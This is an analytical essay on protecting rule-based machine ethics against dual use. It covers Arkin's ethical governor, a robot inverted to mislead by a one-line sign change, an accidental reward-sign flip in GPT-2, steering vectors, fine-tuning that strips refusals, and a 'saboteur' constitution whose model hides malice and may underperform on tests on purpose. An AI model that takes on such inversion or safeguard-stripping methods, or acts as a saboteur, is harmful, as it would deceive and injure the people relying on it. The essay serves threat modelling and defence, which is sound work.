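# Protecting rule-based machine ethics against dual use

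## What rule-based machine ethics is and how it can be put to other uses

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that weigh the ethics of their own actions. The field developed around systems that act without a person approving each step, such as driverless cars, care robots and armed drones. Philosophers and lawmakers argue over what such machines should do. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) addresses the engineering problem of making sure a machine acts on the answer once a society has one.

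In rule-based machine ethics, someone writes ethical standards down explicitly, as code, logic or plain text, and the machine checks its actions against them. Another approach is to let the machine learn right from wrong, for instance by rewarding it in training for choices that people judge good. The two approaches can overlap. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes medical software that derived general rules from training cases and then used them to advise nurses, with reasons, on matters such as whether to try again with a patient who refuses an antibiotic. The software counts as rule-based because its rules, though learned from examples, were written out.

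Written rules let an inspector read and test the machine's standards before anyone switches it on. Their well-known weakness is that the designer has to choose them in advance, and Nallur notes that a machine working from a fixed list copes badly with situations nobody foresaw. People can misuse the machine because of a more basic weakness, which is that whoever controls the file containing the rules can edit them. Charisi and colleagues observe that people have their own reasons to behave well, while a machine's good behaviour always traces back to its design. Whoever controls the design therefore controls the ethics, and an army or a company that buys an ethical machine may want different ones.

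### The ethical layer

In robots, the rules often sit in an ethical layer, a module added to the robot's ordinary controller. The layer repeatedly generates possible actions, predicts their results, scores those results against the rules, and then blocks or enforces an action. The term comes from *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016).

For example, a robot might be crossing a yard while a person looking at their phone walks towards an open hole. The layer first lists what the robot could do next: stand still, carry on with its errand, turn away, or move into the person's path. It then runs a quick simulation of each option, using a model of the yard and the robot and assuming the person stays on the same course. Suppose the designer scores an outcome with no harm as 0, a minor collision as 4 and a fall into the hole as 10. Standing still, carrying on and turning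 away all let the person fall, so each scores 10 for the person. Moving into the person's path causes a minor collision and scores 4, so the layer overrides the errand and makes the robot intercept the person. In Vanderelst and Winfield's version, the layer steps in only if there is a clear difference between the best and worst scores; otherwise the controller carries on as normal.

The robot in this example takes a knock it could have avoided by turning away. Whether it should take the knock depends on whose outcome counts first, which the designer has to decide. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, built a small programming language for such layers, in which the designer ranks individuals first and outcomes second. They then used model checking, an automatic search through every state a model can reach, to confirm that their model of a layer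 chooses actions that keep people from harm whenever it can. The language cannot assess whether the designer's ranking is a good one, so the same software would also run a robot that puts its owner's property above a stranger's life.

Only the scoring step contains any ethics. Listing options, predicting what people will do and overriding a controller are general abilities, useful to anyone with a goal that involves people.

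### Arkin's governor, from the drone to the clinic

The best-known ethical layer for weapons is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed in the late 2000s with US Army funding. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) summarises Arkin's argument that, because human soldiers often break the laws of war, an armed robot only has to break them less often to be an improvement.

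The governor sits between a drone's controller and its weapons. (The name alludes to the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe speeds.) When the controller proposes to fire, the governor checks the proposal against two sets of rules. Prohibitions come largely from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals or cultural property. Obligations come from the orders for the particular mission, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. A shot is allowed only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation calls for it. The governor then looks for the way of carrying it out that does the least damage to bystanders and buildings, and blocks the shot if it finds no acceptable option. In one simulated test, the drone came upon enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, inside a zone that the mission had cleared for attack. The controller proposed to fire, but the governor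 blocked the shot because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, and it reported which rule had applied.

The original design includes a way to switch off individual rules, which could be misused. Each rule has a field that marks it active or inactive, and an inactive rule has no effect. There are good reasons for this, since missions differ and operators may need overrides. The design also requires special two-key permission before anyone changes the rules taken from the laws of war.

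It is unclear how well the governor would work in a real war. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the system was a proof of concept and "not intended to be fielded". The technology writer Paul Hyman reports that Arkin did not know whether the US Department of Defense meant to use it. Schieman does not rule out a machine that follows the laws of war, but argues that building one is much harder than people tend to assume, because the laws are abstract and vary in kind, and a programmer would have to spell out many distinctions that soldiers grasp intuitively. Nallur says that no known governor could work out whether a use of force is proportionate. Arkin's prototype avoided this problem by having a human assign each target its military importance and by looking up the tolerable damage in a table, so whoever fills in the table still has to make the hard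 judgement.

The governor's second application was in health care. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the facial muscles, so patients look blank whatever they feel. Carers misread them, and the relationship suffers. In *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators*, Arkin proposed a small humanoid robot to sit in on their meetings, and stated that part of its software was an ethical architecture "developed earlier for the military". In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin (2015) adapted the governor for this role.

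The robot mediator keeps the military system's two-stage structure, in which one part turns sensor data into logical statements and another applies rules to them. Its six rules come from clinical manuals instead of the laws of war. Four are prohibitions against the patient yelling, swearing, interrupting or withdrawing into silence. The other two are obligations that the patient stay until the session ends and that everyone remain safe. The output also had to change, because the military system only grants or refuses permission to fire, while a mediator needs a range of responses. When a rule is broken, the robot might turn its head to the patient and suggest calming down.

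An occupational therapy expert who reviewed the rules told Shim and Arkin that some of the robot's interventions blamed patients and needed rewording. Nothing in the architecture could have caught this flaw. According to the project page *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the team later filmed the robot at work and interviewed people aged 60 or older about whether it had responded appropriately. This modest test measured opinions of staged scenes, not effects on patients.

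This is a very benign example of repurposing. Arkin told Weng that the whole point of the architecture was to be general and not tied to one set of circumstances. That generality allows harmful uses as well as benign ones, because someone who can replace the laws of war with clinical rules by changing a few fields of a data structure can also replace the clinical rules with some other list.

### Written rules for language models

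A language model produces text by calculating, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. It does this using its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, often many billions of them. People don't write these numbers by hand; software adjusts them little by little during training until the output improves.

Developers use written rules with such models in two ways. The first is to guide training with a document, which some developers call a constitution and others a policy or a specification. In one common method, the model drafts an answer to a difficult request, criticises the draft against a principle from the document, and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a further round, a model compares pairs of answers and marks which one fits the document better, and training adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer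 more likely. One result is that the model refuses certain requests.

In the second, the developer applies the rules at run time. The developer either places the policy text in the model's input, ahead of the user's request, or has another model check each request and answer against the policy and block those that break it. This arrangement is close to a robot's ethical layer. The rules remain a separate text, and anyone who controls the surrounding software can delete or replace them.

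A constitution used in training, unlike a governor's rules, shapes the model's weights, so the model would go on answering as before even if the developer threw the document away. There is no line of code to find and change. Without a line to inspect, much of the appeal of written rules is also lost. Charisi and colleagues note that learning systems in general mostly give the right result, but that it is hard to certify that they always will. Reading the constitution shows what the developer wanted, which is weaker evidence of how the system will behave than reading a governor's rules.

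Fine-tuning can still change rules that are spread through a model's weights. This means training a finished model further on new examples to change its behaviour, and it usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing that the original training took. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the firm's style, but the same procedure with different examples can teach a model to stop refusing requests.

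Who can do this depends on who holds the weights, because anyone with a copy of the file can run the model, fine-tune it and pass it on without telling the maker. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the maker cannot recall the copies. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the provider controls. Customers use the model over a network without access to the weights, although some providers let them order fine-tuning under the provider's own checks.

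### Dual use and four kinds of repurposing

Dual use began as a term of export control. The European Union's 2021 regulation applies it to items, including software, that serve both civil and military purposes. Hähnel (2024) lists this definition alongside three looser ones in *Conceptualizing dual use*. In everyday and philosophical usage, the term means that the same thing can do good or harm. Hähnel's example is a pattern-recognition program that could identify cancer cells or military targets.

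The distinction between civil and military uses is different from the distinction between good and harmful ones. Arkin built the governor for an army in order to spare civilians, while a company could turn a care robot against its patients in a purely civilian setting. For machines with ethical rules, it therefore makes sense to define dual use so that it covers both distinctions. A technology is dual-use if it was made for benign ends but can also serve harmful or military ones. Repurposing such a technology means using it for an end its maker excluded or did not intend, with or without altering it.

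The crudest way to repurpose a rule-based system is to remove its rules. In Arkin's simulations, the controller proposed to fire on every enemy target it had identified, by design, so that the governor would have something to stop. Removing the governor leaves only that controller. The equivalent for a language model is fine-tuning it until it no longer refuses.

Rewriting the rules changes a system's purpose but leaves the rest of the system in place. The most extreme form is inversion, which keeps a system's abilities but reverses what it counts as good. Vanderelst and Winfield changed one line of code in a robot that had helped a player win a shell game, and the robot then misled her. Most rewriting is milder and has a respectable reason, as when an AI company supplies a government version of its commercial model that refuses fewer requests.

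Isaac Asimov's 1947 story "Little Lost Robot" describes a case of this kind. The robots in his fiction obey a First Law, under which they may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Staff at a research station in space work near radiation that is safe for people in short doses but destroys robots. The robots keep rushing in to rescue the staff, so the station has the manufacturer supply a few robots whose First Law omits the part about inaction. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, realizes that this change, meant to stop the robots from interrupting work, also makes them able to kill. Such a robot could let go of a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it was quick enough to catch it, and then not catch it.

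In Asimov's stories, the laws are hard to remove because they are part of the basic design of the robot's brain, so a customer who wanted them changed had to go to the manufacturer. A real ethical layer lacks this protection because it is a separate module. A trained model looks more like Asimov's robots because its rules are spread throughout it, but fine-tuning can change those rules, and his robots had no equivalent of fine-tuning.

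Someone who cannot change the rules can still feed the system false facts. The governor works on statements such as "the target is near a medical facility", which other software derives from sensors and maps. If the map omits the hospital, the governor won't apply the prohibition, even though it is still in force. A language model has even less information, since it often knows about the user only what the user types, and a burglar can claim to be a locksmith. If a system learns from its users, bad input can also change the system itself. Charisi and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 and took offline 16 hours later, after users had trained it to make objectionable statements just by talking to it, which required no technical knowledge.

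Finally, a user can leave the system unchanged and use it for a purpose the rules do not mention. The Parkinson's robot measures how loudly a patient speaks and how long the patient stays silent. An insurer might find those records useful, and none of the robot's six rules covers what happens to them. A model whose policy forbids help with building weapons may still sort intercepted messages for a secret police force. Checks for tampering do not detect such uses, because the system has not been altered.

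Hosting a model prevents customers from accessing its weights, so only the provider, or someone who breaks into its servers, can remove or rewrite the rules in them. Hosting offers much less protection against false statements in requests, or against ordinary-looking tasks whose purpose the customer does not disclose.

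## Testing how small a change turns an ethical machine against people

Inverting a machine's ethical rules makes it more dangerous than removing them, because the machine then uses all its abilities to cause harm. Inversion is harder to prevent if it takes one edit rather than months of skilled work, because a safeguard then has to stop anyone who can open the file, not just a few well-funded opponents. Vanderelst and Winfield inverted their shell-game robot with a one-line edit.

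### Two robots and a shell game

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups, shuffles the cups and takes bets on where the ball is. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a player with a robot assistant called Walter, whose X-ray vision reveals the ball. Walter points to the correct cup whenever the player reaches for a wrong one.

For the laboratory version, the experimenters replaced the cups with two marked spots, or buttons, on the floor of an arena measuring 3 by 2.5 metres. A player pressed a button by walking onto it, winning at the correct button and losing at the wrong one. Two Naos, humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall, took part. One stood in for the human player, and the other was the assistant, which had an ethical layer. Before each trial, the experimenters told the assistant which button was correct and set the player walking towards one of the two.

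About once a second, the assistant's layer evaluated five actions: staying put, walking to the left or right button, and pointing at the left or right button. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up. It compared the player's direction of travel with the direction of each button and assumed the player was heading for the closer match. Then it extended both robots' paths at their estimated speeds. If the paths came within half a metre of each other, it predicted that both robots would stop there, since both had collision avoidance. If the action involved pointing, it predicted that the player would change course and go to the button the assistant pointed at.

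The layer then gave each predicted outcome a score:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(d − t)))

Here d is the distance in metres between a robot's final position and the wrong button. Vanderelst and Winfield set the constant t at 0.25 and the constant β at 10. The score is exactly one half when d equals t, and β makes it climb steeply around that distance. A player who ends on the wrong button has d = 0 and scores 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08. If the buttons are 1.5 metres apart, a player on the correct one scores 1/(1 + e^−12.5), or about 1.00.

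The layer works out this score twice for every action, once for the player and once for the assistant. A single line of code then turns the two scores into the number on which the layer acts, and Vanderelst and Winfield wrote that line in three ways:

- For an ethical robot, q = q_human.
- For an egoistic robot, q = q_robot.
- For an aggressive robot, q = −q_human.

The layer enforces the action with the highest q, provided that the highest and lowest values differ by more than 0.2.

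The table below is a worked example of a trial in which the player is walking towards the wrong button. The assumptions are that the assistant starts midway between the buttons, 0.75 metres from each, and that if it walks to the wrong button, it gets there first, so the player stops half a metre short.

| Assistant's action | Where the player ends | Ethical q | Egoistic q | Aggressive q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
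| Stay put | Wrong button | 0.08 | 0.99 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the correct button | Wrong button | 0.08 | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the wrong button | Half a metre from the wrong button | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.92 |
| Point at the correct button | Correct button | 1.00 | 0.99 | −1.00 |
| Point at the wrong button | Wrong button | 0.08 | 0.99 | −0.08 |

The ethical robot points at the correct button, and the player turns round and wins. The egoistic robot ignores the player and walks to the correct button itself. The egoistic robot's best action scores less than 0.01 higher than staying put, but the layer still intervenes because the threshold compares the best action with the worst. For the aggressive robot, three actions have the same score, −0.08. In the experiment it stayed put, and the player lost.

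When the player starts towards the correct button, the ethical robot has nothing to fix, so it does not interfere. The egoistic robot again heads for the correct button and blocks the player's way. For the aggressive robot, pointing at the wrong button now scores −0.08 and everything else scores about −1.00, so it points at the wrong button. The player then changes course and loses.

Even without inversion, the formula is flawed because it measures the player's distance from the wrong button, not whether the player wins. If the assistant blocks a player just short of the correct button, the player still scores about 1.00 but wins nothing. An evaluator who tested only the inverted versions could miss this kind of fault in the original.

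### Why helping and harming need the same knowledge

Vanderelst and Winfield call their result "hardly surprising". To keep the player from losing, the assistant needs to predict where the player is going, and it needs a record of which button costs money and a model of how the player responds to pointing. Misleading the player requires the same information, so an engineer who wants the robot to help cannot leave any of it out. As robots model people's weaknesses and emotions more accurately, someone who inverts such a robot gets those models too.

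The design of an ethical layer makes the problem worse because ranking five actions from best to worst for the player also identifies the worst one. The minus sign only makes the robot choose that action instead of the best one, so the person who adds it does not need to know anything about shell games or people.

Plenty of harm takes much less knowledge than help does. A heavy robot, for example, can injure someone just by driving straight ahead. The claim that harming and helping need the same knowledge fits deception and other harm aimed at a particular person, where the attacker has to predict how the victim will react.

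Negating a single number reverses some kinds of written rules more easily than others. Arkin's ethical governor checks a list of separate prohibitions, which have no such number, so inverting them would mean rewriting each one as an order. The governor later searches for the least damaging way to attack. That search depends on a number, and negating it would make the governor search for the most damaging way. An evaluator should therefore look first for any place where a system minimises or maximises a quantity that stands for harm.

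Language models also seem to need knowledge of bad behaviour to avoid it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice questions that each had one plainly misaligned option. The model picked that option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when asked to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose. The researchers only wanted to check that their questions were clear, and describing what a bad AI would do is different from behaving like one. Still, one instruction was enough to get the model to identify the bad answers almost perfectly.

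### Reversed signs in two learned systems

In 2019, OpenAI accidentally inverted a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team trained GPT-2, an early model that continues whatever text it is given, to write in styles that people liked. Hired labellers read four continuations of the same passage and picked the best. The team trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then adjusted GPT-2 to produce text that the reward model scored highly. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach GPT-2 a cheerful style, and labellers preferred its writing to the original model's 88% of the time.

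A model trained only to maximise such a score tends to drift into nonsense that scores well. To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to maximise the reward minus a penalty that grew as the text moved away from ordinary language.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, because it also turns the penalty for abandoning ordinary language into a bonus. But the same bug reversed the penalty a second time, which restored its original sign. GPT-2 therefore kept writing natural language while it learned to write whatever people liked least. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The team was asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

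Nobody had set explicit text as a goal. The labellers' honest disapproval supplied the target, just as the player's losses did for the aggressive robot. Vanderelst and Winfield's edit changed a working robot at once, whereas the bug took effect through training and so required a whole training run. Ziegler and colleagues say that the inverted model's output was not gibberish, but they give no test scores for it, so it is unclear how much ability survived.

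The drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals deliberately reversed a sign in its software, which proposes candidate drugs, predicts their effects and penalizes those likely to be toxic. The software has much the same structure as an ethical layer, except that its scores also guide the next round of proposals. In 2021, an arms control conference in Switzerland invited the company to speak about how others might misuse such tools. To prepare, its scientists made the software reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the software generated 40,000 toxic candidates within hours. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, puts the time at under six hours.

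King's College London calls these candidates highly toxic, which is stronger than the evidence allows. The company's own models predicted the toxicity, and nobody made or tested any of the candidates. The review concludes more narrowly that the study showed how easily someone could redirect the software and how much the redirected search turned up, which is what matters for judging inversion. The six hours are not a reliable estimate of the time an outsider would need, because the people who made the change had built the software and had spent decades in the field.

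### The AI alignment paradox

In all of these systems, the programmers wrote down what counted as good as a quantity with a sign. A finished language model instead holds its values in billions of weights. In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, West and Aydin (2024) argue that the better developers align a model's behaviour with their goals and values, the easier they may make it for someone else to turn the model to opposing values. The article is an opinion piece without experiments, published in March 2025 in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine.

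They argue that alignment sharpens a model's distinction between good and bad answers, which also makes it more separate from everything else the model has learned, such as grammar or geography. Someone who located the distinction could then flip it without changing the rest. They outline three ways to do this.

The most literal method uses a steering vector. While a language model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Researchers calculate the vector by taking the average difference between the states that come before one kind of answer and those that come before the opposite kind. Adding the vector to the model's state as it runs pushes its answers toward the first kind, and subtracting it pushes them toward the second. West and Aydin give the example of a question about Vladimir Putin that a model could answer favourably, neutrally or critically. They expect the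 states for favourable answers to be well separated from the rest in a strongly aligned model, so that one fixed shift reliably turns a neutral answer into a favourable one. In a weakly aligned model the states overlap, and the same shift often fails.

Another route is conversation. Users have talked chatbots into hostile personas, sometimes over hours, and West and Aydin cite others' work suggesting that this is more effective on models with a sharper sense of good and bad. The last route leaves the original model unchanged and uses a second model to rewrite its answers to suit other values. The second model must be trained on matched pairs of texts, and West and Aydin point out that a well-aligned model is good at producing them because it readily corrects slanted text.

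The rewriting example is the weakest support for their case. It leaves the aligned model's values unchanged, and the attack is easy because the model is good at editing. Any model that writes well and follows instructions could supply the pairs, even one with no particular values.

Later experiments on steering count against the Putin example. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built steering vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. If West and Aydin are right, behaviours whose good and bad examples lie far apart should be easier to steer, but Bas and Novak found no relationship (a correlation of −0.045). Steering also made the model less coherent. Its average coherence score was 49 out of 100, compared with about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt. This weakens the idea that an attacker can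 reverse one trait and leave everything else intact. However, Bas and Novak compared different behaviours within one model, while the paradox is about the same behaviour in models that are more or less aligned. They also found that undesirable traits, such as making things up and seeking power, were among the easiest to strengthen.

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering a model along a direction that separates two behaviours very well can produce the opposite of the intended behaviour. A developer who tries to make a model safer this way, without checking the result, could make it less safe. This does little to stop an attacker, who can try both signs of the vector and keep the one that works. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that steering derived from one narrow task could make a model misbehave broadly, to a degree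 that varied between models.

The best evidence for the paradox comes from fine-tuning. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained copies of two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, which were safe answers in one task and positive film reviews in the other. They then trained each copy on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The copies trained on the most good examples started out best, but they deteriorated fastest and ended up worse than the others. In tests on models of three sizes, the larger ones also deteriorated faster at first.

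Ji and colleagues explain this by comparing a model to a spring. Its original training involves far more text than its alignment does, so alignment stretches the model away from its original state, and it tends to return. In a related test, they saved a model at several stages of fine-tuning and found that training it back to an earlier stage was easier than training it forward to a later one. This held in all 27 comparisons, though in the closest one the training errors were 0.1719 and 0.1721.

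On this explanation, though, the models are returning to their original state rather than reversing their ethics. Their decline slowed as they neared the state they were in before anyone taught them to behave well. An attacker who only triggers this return gets a model that is indifferent to harm, and would need to do something more to get one that seeks it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still relies on the finding that deeper alignment reverts faster, but the experiments behind that finding used models that are tiny and old by current standards.

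Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) come closer to a true inversion in *Open Character Training*. They wrote 11 constitutions, each a list of about ten first-person statements, and used the same process to train three small open-weight models on each one. One constitution described an assistant devoted to the flourishing of humanity, and another described a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. The process worked for both. The saboteur's training shifted some character traits in the opposite direction from the benevolent constitutions, for example by making the models more argumentative. Someone with this training code can therefore get a hostile assistant by replacing about ten sentences and the sample questions that go with them. But every version started from the same released models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better-aligned starting point would have been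 easier to turn against people.

These results support the claim that people with access to the weights can easily misalign current models. Whether better alignment makes this even easier, as the paradox holds, is still an open question, and only Ji and colleagues varied the amount of alignment. If it does, the cause may be the order of training. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that West co-authored, blames adding values after a model has acquired its core abilities. If that is right, different training methods might remove the problem, but the paper is a call for reform and does not show that the alternative works.

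### Objections to the robot experiment

The shell game is a very easy setting for inversion. The experimenters told the assistant which button was correct, and the player was a robot programmed to obey any pointing, so the deception could not fail. A person who had lost twice on Walter's advice would probably stop taking it. Vanderelst and Winfield show three runs for each combination of robot and starting direction. Because the program is simple, these runs are enough to establish what the edited line does, but not how much harm an inverted robot could do to people who can become suspicious.

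Winfield's blog post about the experiment also drew engineering objections from readers. One doubted that any serious designer would put a robot's ethics in a single score, and suggested several independent checks, including a separate processor wired directly to the motors. Another, Marius Stücheli, proposed combining the ethical score with a score for effectiveness, so that reversing the total would produce a robot that aimed at harm but was bad at achieving it. The GPT-2 accident partly supports this idea, because reversing the whole sum normally produces gibberish. But in that accident a second flip restored the fluency, and an attacker who can reach the separate terms could do the same on purpose.

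A more basic objection is that nobody needs an ethical robot to build a harmful one. An arms manufacturer can write a targeting program from scratch, and a driverless car has to predict the movements of pedestrians whether or not it has explicit ethics. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that attackers can also hack robots without ethics, but argue that these robots are much harder to turn into weapons. In an explicitly ethical robot, a few rules control all the behaviour, so an attacker only has to change those rules.

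This reply is plausible but untested. In the shell game, the ethical layer gives an attacker a ready-made ranking of outcomes for a particular person and the power to override everything else the robot is doing, both of which an ordinary controller lacks. How much work these save depends on the robot. They might save little in a car that already tracks pedestrians and plans a path around them, because an attacker could reverse the part of the planner that avoids collisions. They could save a lot in a care robot, whose ethical layer may contain its only model of what upsets a patient. The experiment has no comparison robot with the same abilities but no ethical layer, so it cannot show how much the layer helps an attacker.

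Vanderelst and Winfield do not expect engineering alone to solve the problem. They suggest that a robot could authenticate its rules with a secure server, but they doubt that this would deter determined attackers, and they call for legislation.

### What to record in an inversion test

In an inversion test, someone with a stated level of access tries to make a system pursue a stated harmful goal. The evaluator should choose the goal beforehand, because otherwise almost any malfunction can count as success. The goal should also require the system to work against people, for example by giving bad advice to a user who asked for good advice. Getting a model to stop refusing requests is not enough, because that only removes a safeguard.

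The size of the change, in lines of code, rules or training examples, is the easiest thing to record, though it can mislead on its own. One line was enough in the shell game, but the people who changed it had written the program and knew which line to change. The evaluator should also record how long it took to find the right place and whether an ordinary inspection would reveal the change, since a missing minus sign is much harder to spot than a missing module.

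The evaluator should record skill separately for the same reason. In every case described here, the people who inverted the system, deliberately or by accident, had built it or designed its training, so their results show what an insider can do. To learn what an outsider can do, the evaluator should repeat the test with a competent engineer who has the files and the public documentation but has never seen the system.

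A measure of the attacker's effort should include computing, working time and failed attempts. The most useful comparison is with the effort needed to reach the same harmful goal using similar parts and no ethical layer. If inverting the ethical robot takes an afternoon and building an equivalent without the layer takes a year, the layer has made the attacker's job much easier. If both take an afternoon, the layer adds little to the danger, and protecting it will not achieve much.

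Ability retained is the hardest to measure, because an inverted system may do badly on a test on purpose. Maiya and colleagues gave their models standard tests before and after training. On a broad exam of academic knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.4% before training, 53.9% after training as a saboteur, and 64.1% after training to be devoted to human flourishing. Some of the saboteur's missing points may reflect sabotage rather than lost ability, because its constitution told it to give plausible answers that mislead, and its training examples included subtly wrong ones. Another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, dropped only from 74.1% to 73.5% on the same exam after saboteur training. An evaluator can reduce the ambiguity by including tasks on which a hostile system has reason to do well, such as predicting what a person will do next, and by measuring how well it achieves the harmful goal.

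## Deciding whom the safeguard must withstand and whether to build the machine

A password on the settings menu stops a patient from changing a care robot's rules, but it doesn't stop the company that set the password. Before choosing a protection, a designer has to decide whom it must stop and find out what those people can already access.

### Who can change what

The table lists six positions from which someone can repurpose a system, in rough order of increasing control.

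| Position | What they can alter | What may still hold against them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | What they tell or show the system, and any settings left open to them | Rules the user cannot edit |
| Business deploying the system | Policy text, filters, settings, and the information the system receives | Rules trained into the weights, and the provider's own checks |
| Owner of the device | Software, sensors and hardware in their possession | Hardware that runs only approved software |
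| Holder of the weights | Any learned behaviour, through fine-tuning | Only safeguards that survive further training |
| Manufacturer | Everything, before sale and through updates | Outside inspection and the law |
| State that can compel the manufacturer | Everything the manufacturer can alter, and often the law as well | Courts, or a manufacturer that is unable to comply |

One organisation can hold several positions. A hospital that buys a robot both owns and deploys it. If the model runs on the robot itself (edge deployment), the hospital may also hold the weights. An outside attacker starts with none of these positions and has to take over someone else's, for instance by stealing a password, a copy of the weights, or the secret key the manufacturer uses to approve updates.

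Suppose a care robot has a rule against repeating what a patient says in private. If the rule is an ordinary setting, a curious relative can switch it off. Moving the setting to a menu that only the care company can open stops the relative, but the company may want the recordings for a dispute with the family. If the manufacturer builds the rule into the software instead, the company's managers cannot remove it without hiring an engineer to replace the software, even though they own the robot. Hardware that runs only approved software may stop the engineer too. In that case, only people who work for the manufacturer or can give it orders can still change the rule.

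Winfield goes through a similar sequence in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018). To prevent users or support engineers from choosing bad ethics settings, by mistake or on purpose, Winfield would remove the settings and hard-code the rules. Hard-coding does not stop a hacker, who might alter the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars at once. Winfield sees no technical remedy for a dishonest manufacturer, and cites Volkswagen's 2015 diesel emissions scandal. That leaves fear of exposure as the main deterrent, with some help from ethical standards for robot makers.

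Removing every setting would also remove choices that may belong with the user. Charisi and colleagues suggest that the user of a care robot might reasonably choose how much privacy it gives them, whereas the law might fix the ethics of a driverless car. They also want regulators to be able to read a robot's rules, perhaps in a standard markup language. Winfield cites such a script as an example of rules that a user or engineer could tamper with. Both concerns can be met if many people can read the script but very few can change it.

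A safeguard must also withstand people who mean no harm. Charisi and colleagues imagine children who learn that driverless cars slow down for them and make a game of it, until the delays annoy passengers so much that someone disables the safeguard.

A state can get past a safeguard without attacking it by ordering the manufacturer to approve a different version of the software. Every lock in the robot will accept that version because the approval is genuine. A state can also apply pressure without giving an order, as the US government did to the AI company Anthropic over its limits on military use. A manufacturer can reduce what such an order would achieve by giving up its own powers. For example, it can sell robots that accept no updates, but then it cannot repair faults either.

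### Robustness as a cost

Most safeguards fail if someone spends enough on defeating them, so it helps to ask how much an adversary has to spend. Someone who wants a system without its safeguard can strip the safeguard out or find a substitute, meaning another system that does the same job without the restriction. A sensible adversary does whichever is cheaper. If S is the cost of stripping and R is the cost of the substitute, the adversary pays

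C = min(S, R)

S includes labour, computing, failed attempts, the risk of getting caught, and any ability the system loses in the process. R might be the cost of buying a rival product, building one, or adapting an open-weight model.

Suppose an adversary can strip the safeguard for $500 or buy a substitute for $50,000. If the maker improves the safeguard until stripping costs $20,000, the adversary still strips it but pays forty times as much. If the maker then raises the stripping cost to $1 million, the adversary buys the substitute instead, paying only a hundred times the original $500. Whatever the maker spent on raising the stripping cost above $50,000 was wasted against this adversary.

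The increase prevents harm only if it exceeds what the adversary stands to gain. Someone who would gain $10,000 gives up once stripping costs $20,000. Someone who would gain $30,000 gives up only if the maker raises the cost above $30,000. Someone who would gain $200,000 goes ahead whatever the maker does, because the substitute is always available.

Substitutes also get cheaper, which the maker cannot control. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) guessed that models good enough for the military systems of the day would be available to almost anyone within two to three years. If a free model of equal quality appears, R falls to the cost of running it, and an expensive safeguard on the original no longer protects much.

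The effort needed to strip the safeguard depends on the adversary's position. A business can delete its own policy text with no effort, while a user of the same system may spend days trying to talk the model out of following it. If one skilled person strips a model and publishes the result, everyone else only has to download it. For released weights, the relevant estimate is therefore how much effort stripping would take the most capable person willing to share the result.

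The formula assumes that a substitute would do the same job, which is often false for a machine that people already trust. The care company wants recordings from the robot in this patient's room, and no rival product has them. Someone who wants to mislead a patient gains a lot by corrupting the assistant the patient already relies on. In these cases R is very high, and raising the cost of stripping the safeguard remains useful for much longer.

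### Whether to build ethical machines at all

A designer who cannot make inversion difficult enough can still decide not to build the machine. Winfield has changed his mind about building such machines. In an August 2016 blog post about the shell-game experiment by Vanderelst and Winfield, he wrote that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, that driverless cars might leave society no choice, and that the remedy was to make the rules impossible to hack. In the 2018 Robohub article, he doubted that anyone should put ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, even under strong regulation.

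The later article reports no new experiment. Winfield had become less confident in the protections because a determined attacker could steal the keys they rely on. The worry is reasonable, but it is decisive only if inverting a car's ethics is easier than turning the car into a weapon in other ways, and nobody has measured whether it is.

Corruption of this kind is one of four risks that Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, weigh against the benefits. They add that a corrupted machine which is good at moral explanation could talk people into accepting what it does. Their remaining risks would exist even if nobody touched the rules:

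- Copies of one algorithm could spread its programmers' values to people who do not share them, which Cave and colleagues call value imperialism.
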